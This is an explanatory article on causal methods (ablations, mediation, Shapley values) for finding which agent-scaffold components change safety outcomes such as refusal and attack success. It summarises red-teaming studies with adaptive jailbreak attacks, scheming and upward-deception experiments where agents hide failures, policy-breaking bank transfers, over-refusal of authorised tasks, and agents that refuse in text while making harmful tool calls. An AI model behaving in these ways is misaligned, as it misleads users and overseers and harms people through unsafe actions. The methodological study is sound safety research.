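# Finding which part of an agent scaffold causes a safety outcome: causal controls and their limits

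## What does it mean to say that part of an agent scaffold caused a safety outcome?

A language model agent consists of a language model and a scaffold (some papers call it a harness), which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act on something outside the conversation, such as a mailbox or a web browser. Developers often add a scaffold without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but the combined system's safety behaviour can still change. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in chat may carry it out as an agent. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have run several experiments to find out which part of the scaffold produces such a change. They use causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened if one thing had been different, and they face several pitfalls that epidemiologists described decades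 ago.

### One agent run

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange between a model and a tool in five steps. An application sends the model a request along with the tools it can call. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one of them. The application, not the model, runs the code. It then sends the model a second request that includes the tool's output. The model writes a final answer or makes more calls. In OpenAI's example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 25 degrees for Paris, and the model puts that into a sentence.

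A run like this has six parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. The tool specifications tell the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in JSON, a text format that organises data into labelled fields. The user's request, the tool call, the tool output and the final answer follow. The full record of the run is called the trace. Many scaffolds add memory, planning steps and long loops of calls, but a scaffold can also be minimal. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) count any off-the-shelf model with tool specifications in its context as an agent, and they leave out planning and memory.

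Researchers have also run tests with harmful requests instead of questions like the one about Paris. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. Gupta and colleagues gave five models matched versions of the same requests, in chat and with tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

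The change does not always go in that direction. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four GPT models 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without each of five scaffolds for scientific research. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one of three samples was harmful. On undisguised requests, GPT-5.2's rate was 2% without a scaffold, 72% inside DrugAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 2% inside STELLA. Under an adaptive attack, which keeps rewording the request, its rate was 56% without a scaffold and 20 percentage points lower inside CACTUS.

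So scaffolds affect safety outcomes, and the effect varies by model. Lee and colleagues say they do not know which parts are responsible. The possible causes they list include system instructions, extra context, repeated model calls, tool use and orchestration, all of which changed at once when they switched a scaffold on.

### Effects as differences between cells

Part of a scaffold caused a safety outcome if the outcome would have been different had only that part been different. A causal effect is the difference between those two outcomes. The gap between 2% and 72% is a causal effect, but of DrugAgent as a whole.

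This kind of experiment is in one respect easier with models than with people. An experimenter can give the same weights the same request with and without a tool, as many times as they like, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Random sampling makes the answers vary, so the experimenter has to measure the outcome as a rate over many runs, but only the budget limits the number of runs.

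The harder condition to meet is that everything else stays the same. Adding a tool specification also makes the prompt longer, switches the model to another chat template and gives it an option besides replying in text. Each of these is a possible confound, because it changes along with the component under test and could produce the difference in outcome by itself. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) treats confounding within a counterfactual model of causation, in which a control group is good to the extent that it shows what the treated group would have done without the treatment. For a scaffold, the control has to show what the agent would have done without the component, and a bare chat prompt may do that poorly.

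We can write the outcome as Y(c, s), where c is the content (the information the model reads) and s is the structure (the form, channel, timing or action interface through which that information arrives). For example, an experimenter might have a fixed set of harmful requests and, for each, a web page with background on the topic. Then c is 1 if the model sees the page's text and 0 if it does not. Similarly, s is 1 if the model calls a search tool and receives a tool output, and 0 if it is in an ordinary chat with no tools. The table gives invented refusal rates for the four combinations.

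| | Ordinary chat (s = 0) | Search tool (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No page text (c = 0) | 90% | 70% |
| Page text (c = 1) | 80% | 40% |

Two of the cells are familiar systems, a plain chatbot (90%) and a working agent (40%). The experimenter has to build the other two. For the 80% cell, the experimenter pastes the page into the chat. For the 70% cell, the model searches as usual but gets back a placeholder output, which is a result with the informative content removed.

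The content effect is the change in the outcome when only the content changes. In chat it is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), or 80 − 90, a fall of 10 points. With the search tool it is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), or 40 − 70, a fall of 30 points. The structural effect is the change in the outcome when only the structure changes. It is a fall of 20 points without the page (from 90 to 70) and 40 points with it (from 80 to 40). Neither effect has a single value here, because each depends on the value of the other factor.

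The interaction measures that dependence. It is the joint effect of both changes minus the sum of their separate effects, all measured from the plain chatbot. Together the changes cause a fall of 50 points, and separately they cause falls of 10 and 20, so the interaction is a further fall of 20 points. This simplifies to Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0), the expression *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives for any two exposures in epidemiology.

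The share of the 50-point fall in refusal that is attributed to structure depends on which cell of the table the comparison starts from. Adding the search tool alone to the chatbot lowers refusal by 20 points, or 40% of the total. Removing the tool from the working agent while keeping the page raises refusal by 40 points, or 80% of the total. The shares differ because 20 of the 50 points appear only when the page and tool are both present, and only the second comparison includes those points. For the same reason, content's share is either 20% or 60%. Averaging over the two starting points would give structure 60%, but that is a convention and doesn't match any single comparison in the table. A team that builds an agent up from a chatbot and a team that strips a finished agent down can therefore report very different shares for the same component in the same model, without either having made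 a mistake.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The refusal failure rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. In the invented example, it is 10% for the chatbot, 20% with the page alone, 30% with the search tool alone, and 60% with both. The page doubles the failure rate, the tool triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. Because six is two times three, there is no interaction on a ratio scale.

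This also happens in real data. VanderWeele and Knol discuss data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect is about three percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects when measured in differences, but less than their product when measured in ratios. They add that if both factors have any effect, an interaction must show up on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two factors interact conveys little.

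Their practical reason for always looking at differences is that a difference gives a number of cases. In the invented table, removing the search tool cuts failures to a third whether or not the page is present. But it prevents 20 failures per hundred requests without the page and 40 with it, and someone deciding which deployment to fix first needs those counts.

Agent safety studies already use four-cell designs. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and Huang (2026) take one executable workflow and independently vary whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A test that only compared risky-looking forbidden tasks with harmless-looking permitted ones could not have distinguished a model that checks permissions from one that refuses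 anything that looks risky. Content and structure are different factors from these, but the reason for testing their unusual combinations is the same.

### Effects that pass through something else

One part of a scaffold often affects an outcome by changing another part. For example, a model given a search tool reads pages it would never have seen in chat. If it then refuses less often, the cause may be the pages, or it may be the tool itself, regardless of what it retrieved. Statisticians call this a question of mediation. The tool's total effect on refusal consists of an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator (here, the retrieved text), and a direct effect, which does not.

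Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) explains the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or alter the strength of the drug. There are two ways to define what the drug does on its own. The controlled direct effect at a given aspirin dose compares drug with no drug when every patient takes that dose. The natural direct effect makes the same comparison when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect comes from withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken had they been on it.

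The natural and controlled direct effects can differ completely. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment there is no aspirin and the drug alone does nothing. The controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is the drug's full benefit. Similarly, if a model complies only when it has both a tool and a certain page, there would be two defensible answers to whether the tool matters by itself.

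The invented table fits this scheme if the model always finds the page when it has the tool and never sees it otherwise. The total effect of the tool is the fall from 90 to 40. The natural direct effect is the fall of 20 from adding the tool while the model still reads nothing, as it would without the tool. The natural indirect effect is the fall of 10 from showing the model the page in a chat without the tool. The direct and indirect effects add up to 30, which is 20 less than the total effect of 50.

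Pearl's theorem explains the gap. The total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change is removing the tool while keeping the page. That raises refusal by 40 points, so the total is −10 − 40 = −50. In linear models, where effects add up, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe the same fact as two ways to split one total. With the invented numbers, one split assigns 20 points to the direct path and 30 to the indirect, and the other assigns 40 and 10, so the split again depends on the starting cell.

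Robins and Greenland (1992) reached a stricter result in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They showed that randomising the exposure alone never separates direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial where each person goes through both conditions. If the exposure and the intermediate interact, the two effects can't be separated even in a trial that also randomises an intervention to block the intermediate. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the harm blocking the intermediate would remove. For the invented agent, blocking the page recovers 30 of the 50 points. That figure is probably the useful one for a developer deciding whether to filter tool outputs, though it isn't a measure of the page's "share".

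Part of the difficulty in medicine is that researchers can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment only by treating that patient. With a model, the experimenter can save the page that the agent retrieved and paste it into a chat with the same weights, so conditions that are purely hypothetical for a patient can be run. Saving the page does not remove the interaction or divide it up.

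Mediators can also be outside the scaffold. The adaptive attack that Lee and colleagues used bases each new attempt on the target's earlier responses. When a scaffold changes those responses, it also changes the wording of later attempts, so the base model and the agent face different requests. For GPT-5.5, this attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the base model and 60% inside CACTUS, while the success rate for undisguised requests rose by only 4 points in the same scaffold. The 58-point rise is a valid measure of the scaffold's total effect, but it is unknown how much of it comes from changes in the attacker's wording. Replaying the prompts from the agent runs against the base model could begin to show this.

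Robins and colleagues suggest thinking about mediation by splitting the treatment into components instead of intervening on the mediator, an approach that suits scaffolds well. In their smoking example, a cigarette delivers nicotine and a mix of other toxins, and a trial of giving up smoking has only two arms, people who get both and people who get neither. A four-arm trial would add nicotine-free cigarettes and nicotine without the other toxins. Data from the two existing arms can predict the result for nicotine-free cigarettes, but only under strong assumptions. Nicotine must affect heart attacks only through high blood pressure, the other toxins must not affect blood pressure, and nothing unmeasured may influence both blood pressure and heart attacks. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, a trial can check the prediction.

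Comparing chat with a full agent is a two-arm trial of this kind. It omits the chat with the pasted page and the agent with the placeholder output. Anyone who has the model can run these missing arms, so it is hard to justify assuming their results.

### Where content ends and structure begins

A scaffold's content is harder to separate from its structure than nicotine is from a cigarette, because a text model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, the company's programming interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions when a request includes tools. Giving the model a tool therefore also adds text to its input.

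Whether a change to a scaffold counts as form or content can depend on the experimenter's judgment, even when the change is to JSON formatting. To test the format of tool specifications, Pan and colleagues rewrote them as flat text, keeping each tool's name, function and arguments. This removed the brackets and nesting, along with the declarations of argument types and the markers for required arguments. They count all of this as a change of representation, which is reasonable. Another experimenter could just as reasonably count the required markers as content, because they record facts about the tool, such as that it needs a city name before it will run.

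A message's role label, which marks it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, can also be treated as either structure or information. Moving a sentence from the user's message into a tool output changes only the structure if the label is regarded as a channel, but it also changes the information if the label is regarded as a statement of who is speaking and with what authority. Position is ambiguous in the same way, because moving a warning from before a request to after it keeps the words identical but may change what the warning appears to be about. It is also hard to change affordances (which actions are available, regardless of what anyone says about them) without changing information, because making an action available usually lets the model know that it exists.

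The experimenter decides what counts as structure, so a "structural effect" is the effect of changing those items while keeping the rest. Reclassifying the required-argument markers would change the size of both effects without changing any model's behavior. Two studies can each report a large structural effect after changing quite different things. Their results are comparable only to the extent that they changed and kept the same items, so "removing JSON syntax and type declarations" is more informative in a results section than "structure".

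### Four families of control

Scaffold experiments use four main kinds of control. Component ablation removes or swaps one part of the scaffold, such as the system prompt or the tool specifications, and leaves the others in place. Placeholder outputs let the model make its tool calls but return results without the informative content, which fills the cell Y(0, 1). A matched text-only trace shows the model the same content as an agent run, written as ordinary text with no tool calls, which fills Y(1, 0). Activation patching keeps the input the same and copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. For instance, the state might come from a chat in which the model refused and be copied into the matching agent run.

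## What can be learned by removing or swapping components?

Removing the entire scaffold measures its total effect on the safety outcome but can't identify which part causes it. In the chemistry experiments by Lee and colleagues, this effect depends heavily on the model. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate when they put each model into each scaffold and sent the harmful requests undisguised.

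| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

DrugAgent produced the largest rise when used with GPT-5.2, but left GPT-6-Luna's rate unchanged at 4%. Half of the 20 entries are zero or negative. With 50 requests, each request counts for two percentage points, so an entry of 2 or 4 reflects a difference of one or two requests. DrugAgent still raises GPT-5.2's rate from 1.3% to 50% when every sample is counted separately instead of three being scored together.

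Harmful answers from GPT-6-Luna did not become more common inside DrugAgent, but that zero is misleading because the model's open refusals fell from 46% of requests on its own to 8.7% inside the scaffold. Lee and colleagues detected refusals by keyword and harm with judges (language models that score the answers), so an incomplete or chemically wrong answer can count as neither a refusal nor harmful. Lower competence might therefore explain this result, but it doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.2. DrugAgent cut that model's score on 50 graduate-level science questions from 62% to 28% while its attack success rate rose by 70 points, and STELLA raised the score to 76% with no change in attack success. A component can change refusals, harmful answers and competence by different amounts, so an experiment that records only one of them may miss most of the component's effect.

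The effect of changing the scaffold also depends on the model. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models than for weaker ones. The weaker models caused harm in most scaffolds, so switching scaffolds did little to make them safer.

### Removing parts of two scaffolds

Lee and colleagues also disabled parts of STELLA and Biomni under the adaptive attack. These are the attack success rates.

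| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Lee and colleagues do not rule out that tools and memory contribute to the rise, because the parts of these scaffolds depend on each other. STELLA without external tools still has its code interpreter, which the scaffold also uses to produce its final response. Removing an interface can break the workflow, and rewriting the instructions to repair it changes the system under test a second time.

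Other ablations also change more than the component being removed. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of agents that fix software vulnerabilities, redirects any instruction that names a removed tool to the plain shell command. This sensibly keeps the agent from repeatedly trying to call a missing tool, but it means the experiment compares the tool with a substitute and an edited prompt. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing the ledger component also meant removing the controls that relied on it.

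The differences in the table are also small relative to the noise. If we treat the 50 requests as a random sample, a rate near 55% has a standard error of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues ran each adaptive attack only once because of its cost. Comparing results request by request could reduce the error, but a difference of one or two requests would still mean little.

A third problem, which would remain even with unlimited data, is that removing one component at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose that tools alone would raise the rate from 2% to 54%, and so would memory alone. Removing either one would then leave the rate at 54%. Removing both would reveal the redundancy, but the published configurations of STELLA don't include that. An adaptive attack makes such redundancy more likely, because an attacker who fails through one component can reword the request until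 it works through another.

The removals support only the conclusion that neither STELLA's external tools nor its memory is necessary for most of the rise, and that Biomni's tools aren't either. The cause could be the system instructions, the repeated model calls or the orchestration, none of which the experiment removed, or it could be components that can substitute for each other.

### Three measures of a component's contribution

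Let N be the set of all n components, and let v(S) be the attack success rate when only the components in the set S are switched on. There are three common measures of what component i contributes:

- **Add one in:** v({i}) − v(∅), the change from adding i to the bare model.
- **Leave one out:** v(N) − v(N − {i}), the change from removing i from the complete agent.
- **Shapley value:** φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

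The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. If we switch the components on one at a time, the Shapley value of component i is the change in the rate when i is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i.

A hypothetical agent has two components, tools and memory. The attack success rate is 2% for the bare model, 20% with tools only, 6% with memory only and 54% with both. The Shapley value of tools is the average of the increases from adding tools without memory and with it, which is ½ × (20 − 2) + ½ × (54 − 6) = 33 percentage points.

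| | Tools | Memory | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one in | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Leave one out | 48 | 34 | 82 |
| Shapley value | 33 | 19 | 52 |

The total rise is 52 points, of which 30 come from the interaction between the two components (54 − 20 − 6 + 2). Adding each component on its own misses those 30 points, and removing each on its own counts them twice, once for each component. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

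A developer who wants to make the finished agent safer needs the leave-one-out figures. Removing tools would prevent 48 successful attacks per hundred requests and removing memory would prevent 34, but removing both would prevent only 52, less than the sum of 82. If the developer instead has a plain chatbot and is considering adding memory, the relevant figure is the add-one-in result of 4 more successful attacks per hundred requests. Shapley values are useful for a report that has to divide the whole rise into shares that add up. Like the average over starting points in the previous section, though, they don't give the effect of any single change to the agent.

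Shapley values also depend on how the experimenter divides the scaffold. Suppose the memory in the invented agent consists of a store and a retriever, each useless without the other. If the experimenter counts them as two components, the Shapley value of tools falls from 33 to 28 and memory's combined share rises from 19 to 24 (12 for each part), even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Memory's share rises because it now has two parts that can come last in the order and complete the set.

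The number of runs is another obstacle. For a scaffold with n components, removing one at a time requires testing n + 1 configurations, but computing exact Shapley values requires testing 2ⁿ. With five components, 50 requests and three samples per request, the exact Shapley values take 4,800 runs per model.

Real components can show the same pattern as the invented ones, at least in capability experiments. In *Reinforcement Building*, the losses from removing single components add up to far more than the scaffold's whole gain. For example, an instruction to finish only after a checking tool reports a fix helps only an agent that can also view and edit the source code reliably. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, adding only the ledger to a 9-billion-parameter model left its score within noise of the bare model's. Yet removing the ledger and its dependent controls from the complete scaffold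 lowered the score more than removing anything else did.

### A web agent built up in steps

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, step by step to test their effect on safety. They gave each configuration ten harmful requests, three times each. Human raters recorded, among other things, how often the model refused clearly and stopped.

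Two of the additions form a four-cell design. One puts the user's goal in the system prompt. The other, multi-step action generation, has the model choose from a fixed list of browser actions, one step at a time. The table shows the rates of clear refusal.

| | Goal in user's message only | Goal also in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text answer | 100% | 93.3% |
| Multi-step actions | 100% | 73.3% |

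Multi-step actions cut clear refusals by 20 points when the goal was in the system prompt, but had no effect when it wasn't. How much of the total drop is attributed to each change therefore depends on which is made first. Moving the goal first attributes 6.7 points to the goal and 20 to the actions, while adding the actions first attributes all 26.7 points to the goal. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 16.7 for the goal and 10 for the actions.

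The 20-point interaction amounts to six runs out of 30. Three runs of the same request will often have the same outcome, so two requests could account for all six. Each component also changes more than one thing. The goal appears in both the system prompt and the user's message, so any effect could come from the repetition or from its position in the system prompt. The list of actions makes the prompt longer and restricts what the model can write.

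Chiang and colleagues then added the event stream, a running record of the agent's actions and what it has seen on the page. Clear refusals fell by another 20 percentage points, to 53.3%, and the agent completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs. This step adds page content, a history, and the ability to act on the page all at once. They tested it only on top of the other two additions, so the 20-point drop applies only to that order.

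Two further changes start from the complete agent. Removing the module that paraphrases the user's goal raised clear refusals by 13.3 points. This is a leave-one-out figure, so it shouldn't be ranked against the 6.7 points from adding the goal to a chatbot. Replacing the mock-up websites with real ones lowered clear refusals from 53.3% to 10%, which makes the agent look less safe, but it also lowered completed harmful tasks from 33.3% to 3.3%, which makes it look much safer. Chiang and colleagues suggest that real pages are harder for the agent to operate.

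### Removing instructions

Instructions are easier to remove than tools because other parts of the scaffold seldom call them, but removing one can still change more than the experimenter intends. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studied agents that hide a failure from the user, and found that removing a required answer format significantly reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. The formats included choosing one of several options and replying only with a Python data structure. Such a format may push the model to produce an answer, but it may also leave no place to report that something went wrong. Adding an error field while keeping the format could distinguish between these explanations.

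The choice of test cases can also inflate the effect of removing a component. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *SchemeArena* to study scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They kept the tools in each scenario available and varied whether the prompt included a long-term goal, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so and a statement about monitoring. The long-term goal had the strongest effect on how often agents schemed.

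The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a light hint. Some scenarios will have passed this filter by luck, and others because they suit that combination of goal and hint. Scheming would tend to fall in both kinds when the researchers remove the goal. The finding that removing the goal reduces scheming may well hold in unfiltered scenarios, since the shift was sharp in all five agents tested, but the size of the effect was measured on the filtered ones. The same caution applies to any study that collects cases where the full agent fails and then removes parts to see what helps.

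### Replacing a component

An experimenter can also replace a component instead of only removing it. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows what replacement can reveal, although it measures capability and not safety. The agent in the study answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translates structured requests into SQL, the query language, and the agent sees the real names of tables and columns only in these translations. Removing the tool therefore removes both an operation and a source of information.

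They added a condition in which the agent has no translator but can look up the names in a read-only tool. If A is the success rate of the full agent, C the rate without the translator and S the rate with the lookup, then

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C).

The first bracket is the effect of the translator when the agent can see the names either way, and the second is the effect of seeing the names. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of databases, A − C was 6.6 points and not statistically significant, so in an ordinary ablation the translator would appear to hardly matter. But seeing the names helped by 24.9 points, while the translator did 18.3 points worse than a simple lookup.

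The result of an ordinary ablation also depended on what the model could guess. When Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the real names in another set of databases with meaningless codes, success without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. This drop made the translator seem indispensable, but the lookup still scored higher than the translator in all eight combinations of model and database, significantly so in six.

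In the terms of the previous section, S − C is a content effect and A − S is close to a structural one. This split is reliable only to the extent that the lookup and the translator carry the same information. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this by counting the real column names that appeared in everything the agent read before its final query. The two conditions still differ in prompt wording, number of turns and output format, so A − S also includes the effects of those differences.

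Opposite effects could cancel out in a safety experiment as well. For example, having a search tool might make a model refuse less, while warnings on the pages it retrieves make it refuse more. Removing the tool would then seem to do nothing.

Some agents use a separate model call for each role, such as planning or acting, so an experimenter can swap the model in just one role. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Every role starts with a small default model, Llama-3-8B. They replace it with the model under test in all 16 combinations of roles and compute each role's Shapley value from the agent's success on ordinary tasks, so this too is a measure of capability.

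A swap avoids broken workflows because every role still has a model in it, but it measures something different from removal. A role's Shapley value here is the advantage of the test model over Llama-3-8B in that role. If both models plan equally well, planning gets a value of zero, even if the agent would fail completely without a plan. Running the same design with attack success rates would show in which role a model's safety training matters most compared with the default model, but not whether having a planner is dangerous.

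In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a two-role system in which a planner divides the task and an executor calls the tools. A weak planner hurt ordinary performance more than a weak executor did. Attacks inserted at the planner's stage also succeeded more often than those inserted at the executor's. However, attack success tended to rise with performance on ordinary tasks. A weaker model could therefore make the system look safer only because the system can no longer finish what the attacker wants. To rule this out, a swap experiment needs to include harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

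### Components that cause harm only together

The clearest safety evidence that components interact comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They studied scaffolds that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the agent with neither update, with each alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe with neither update and with each alone, and for which each update alone left it useful.

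With both updates applied, 22 of the 157 remaining pairs failed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents handling untrusted data. On two other benchmarks, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 pairs failed. There were also 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every smaller combination was safe. Testing each update separately would have missed all of these failures.

The paper illustrates the mechanism with a bank account. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds an account to the list that this group can access. Bob can access the account only after both updates.

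Chance could produce some of these failures, because an agent that is unsafe in 5% of runs under every configuration would sometimes pass the three screening runs and then fail the fourth. Zhang and colleagues therefore inspect the tool calls, their arguments and the resulting changes for evidence that the violation arises only when both updates are active. Their percentages describe pairs that passed a strict filter on one model, Qwen3-32B, and the three benchmarks build their pairs differently. The counts establish that such failures exist, but are a poor guide to how common they are in deployed agents.

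*Unsafe Only in Combination* introduces CCL-Bench, which converts existing security tests into matched variants with different sets of capabilities. It estimates, for instance, how much risk comes from combining untrusted text, private data and a tool that can send data out, beyond what the separate parts contribute. For three components a, b and c, the usual measure of a three-way interaction is

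v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

Suppose data leaks in 30% of runs with all three capabilities and never otherwise. The three-way interaction is then 30 percentage points. Adding any one capability to the bare model leaves the leak rate at zero, removing any one from the full agent lowers the rate from 30% to zero, and each capability's Shapley value is 10 points.

An interaction like this is partly true by definition, because an agent with no private data cannot leak any. It shows which combinations make harm possible, which is enough for a developer deciding which permissions to grant together. It does not show that the combination made the model more willing to do harm. To test that, the experimenter would have to compare how often the model attempts harm, for example by leaving the outbound tool callable but making it do nothing.

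The most complete study so far of how components interact measures capability. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining several facts, with answers scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. Over ten random seeds, tool use alone scored 0.233 and all five together scored 0.177. Planning had a negative Shapley value, meaning that adding it lowered the score on average over all the orders in which the components could be added.

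There is only weak evidence that some components switch from harmful to helpful depending on which others are present. In a single seed, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, the first change was smaller, from 0.233 to 0.215, and within chance. None of the 20 largest reversals is individually significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and a model with no interactions between components explains 92% of the variation between the 32 scores.

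That good fit is partly due to tool use. Combinations with it average 0.204 and those without it 0.043, so its presence accounts for most of the variation. Liu points out that the tool-use component also contains the command for submitting an answer. Agents without the component lacked the normal way to finish, so its large Shapley value includes an effect that a single line of instructions might have produced.

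The interference nearly disappeared in a more capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all components. It would be risky to assume that safety follows the same pattern, because V³AST-Bench found that the safety of stronger models depended more on the scaffold.

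## Does comparing chat with tool use isolate the effect of tools?

Many studies of agent refusal test only one scaffold component, the tools. In the usual paired design, researchers give a model the same request twice, once in ordinary chat and once with callable tools, and compare the outcomes request by request. Pairing ensures that both conditions get equally hard requests, but other things can still change along with the tools.

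A paired study can rule out retrieved content as one possible confound. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and colleagues recorded models' tool calls without executing them, so no web page or database record could have caused the unsafe calls. Differences in scoring, wording and which requests the researchers count are harder to remove.

### Outcomes that only one arm can produce

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests whether models break a rule more often when they have tools to do so. The experiment simulates a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Two models each received 250 requests in three settings: a chat without tools, an agent whose forbidden transfers go through, and an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocks. That makes 1,500 runs,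 with 50 for each combination of model, setting and type of request.

The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had tools, and how often Mistral gave advice in chat that broke the policy. Llama never gave such advice.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, tools | Mistral 7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | none reported |
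| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract says both models complied perfectly in chat and reached violation rates of up to 85% with tools. But the results show that Mistral did not always comply in chat, and its violation rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools.

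The larger problem is that the chat figure counts unsafe advice, while the agent figure counts forbidden transfers. A chatbot without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so its rate is 0% by design. Yu and colleagues state that the transfer measure does not apply to the chat arm, but they later describe a rise from 0% to as much as 85%. That rise doesn't measure a change in the model's tendency to act unsafely.

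An experimenter could make the two conditions more comparable by asking the chatbot to write out the transfer order it would submit, then checking that order with the same rule used for the tool calls. If the chatbot wrote forbidden orders as often as the agent submitted them, the tool would have let the model carry out forbidden transfers without making it more likely to order them.

Comparisons within the agent arm avoid this problem because they use a single rule. Llama broke the limit in 63% of baseline runs, even without an unusual request, and its rate was 51 points lower for emergencies.

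Another comparison in the study is hard to interpret. For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed ones in 41%, and conclude that blocking hid about half of the unsafe behaviour. But the permissive version of the bank blocks nothing, so attempts and completions should match there. If 41 of the 50 runs in each version attempted a violation, the attempt rate would be 82%, and dividing the 41 violations completed in the permissive version by all 100 runs would give 41%.

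### A refusal and a harmful call in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured a different kind of gap, between a model's final text and its tool calls in the same run. They gave six models harmful requests in six regulated fields, always with tools available. A run counts towards the gap if the model makes at least one forbidden tool call and its final text refuses the request without revealing any of the planted personal data. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as posing each request once in chat and once with tools, but it has no chat arm.

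This definition avoids differences in wording because the model reads only one prompt. However, it measures inconsistency rather than the effect of tools, because it doesn't show what the model would have done without them. For example, a model that never refuses in text has a gap of zero, no matter how many forbidden calls it makes.

The gap appeared in 21% of GPT-5.2's harmful runs under a neutral system prompt and 28% under one that encouraged tool use. It stayed below 10% for the other five models. The rates are higher among runs where the final text refused. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% to 53% for the other four. A prompt that stressed safety lowered the range to 1% to 31%, but 219 cases remained across the six models.

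In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), seven open-weight models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls they made. So an agent that refuses in text may still have taken the harmful action.

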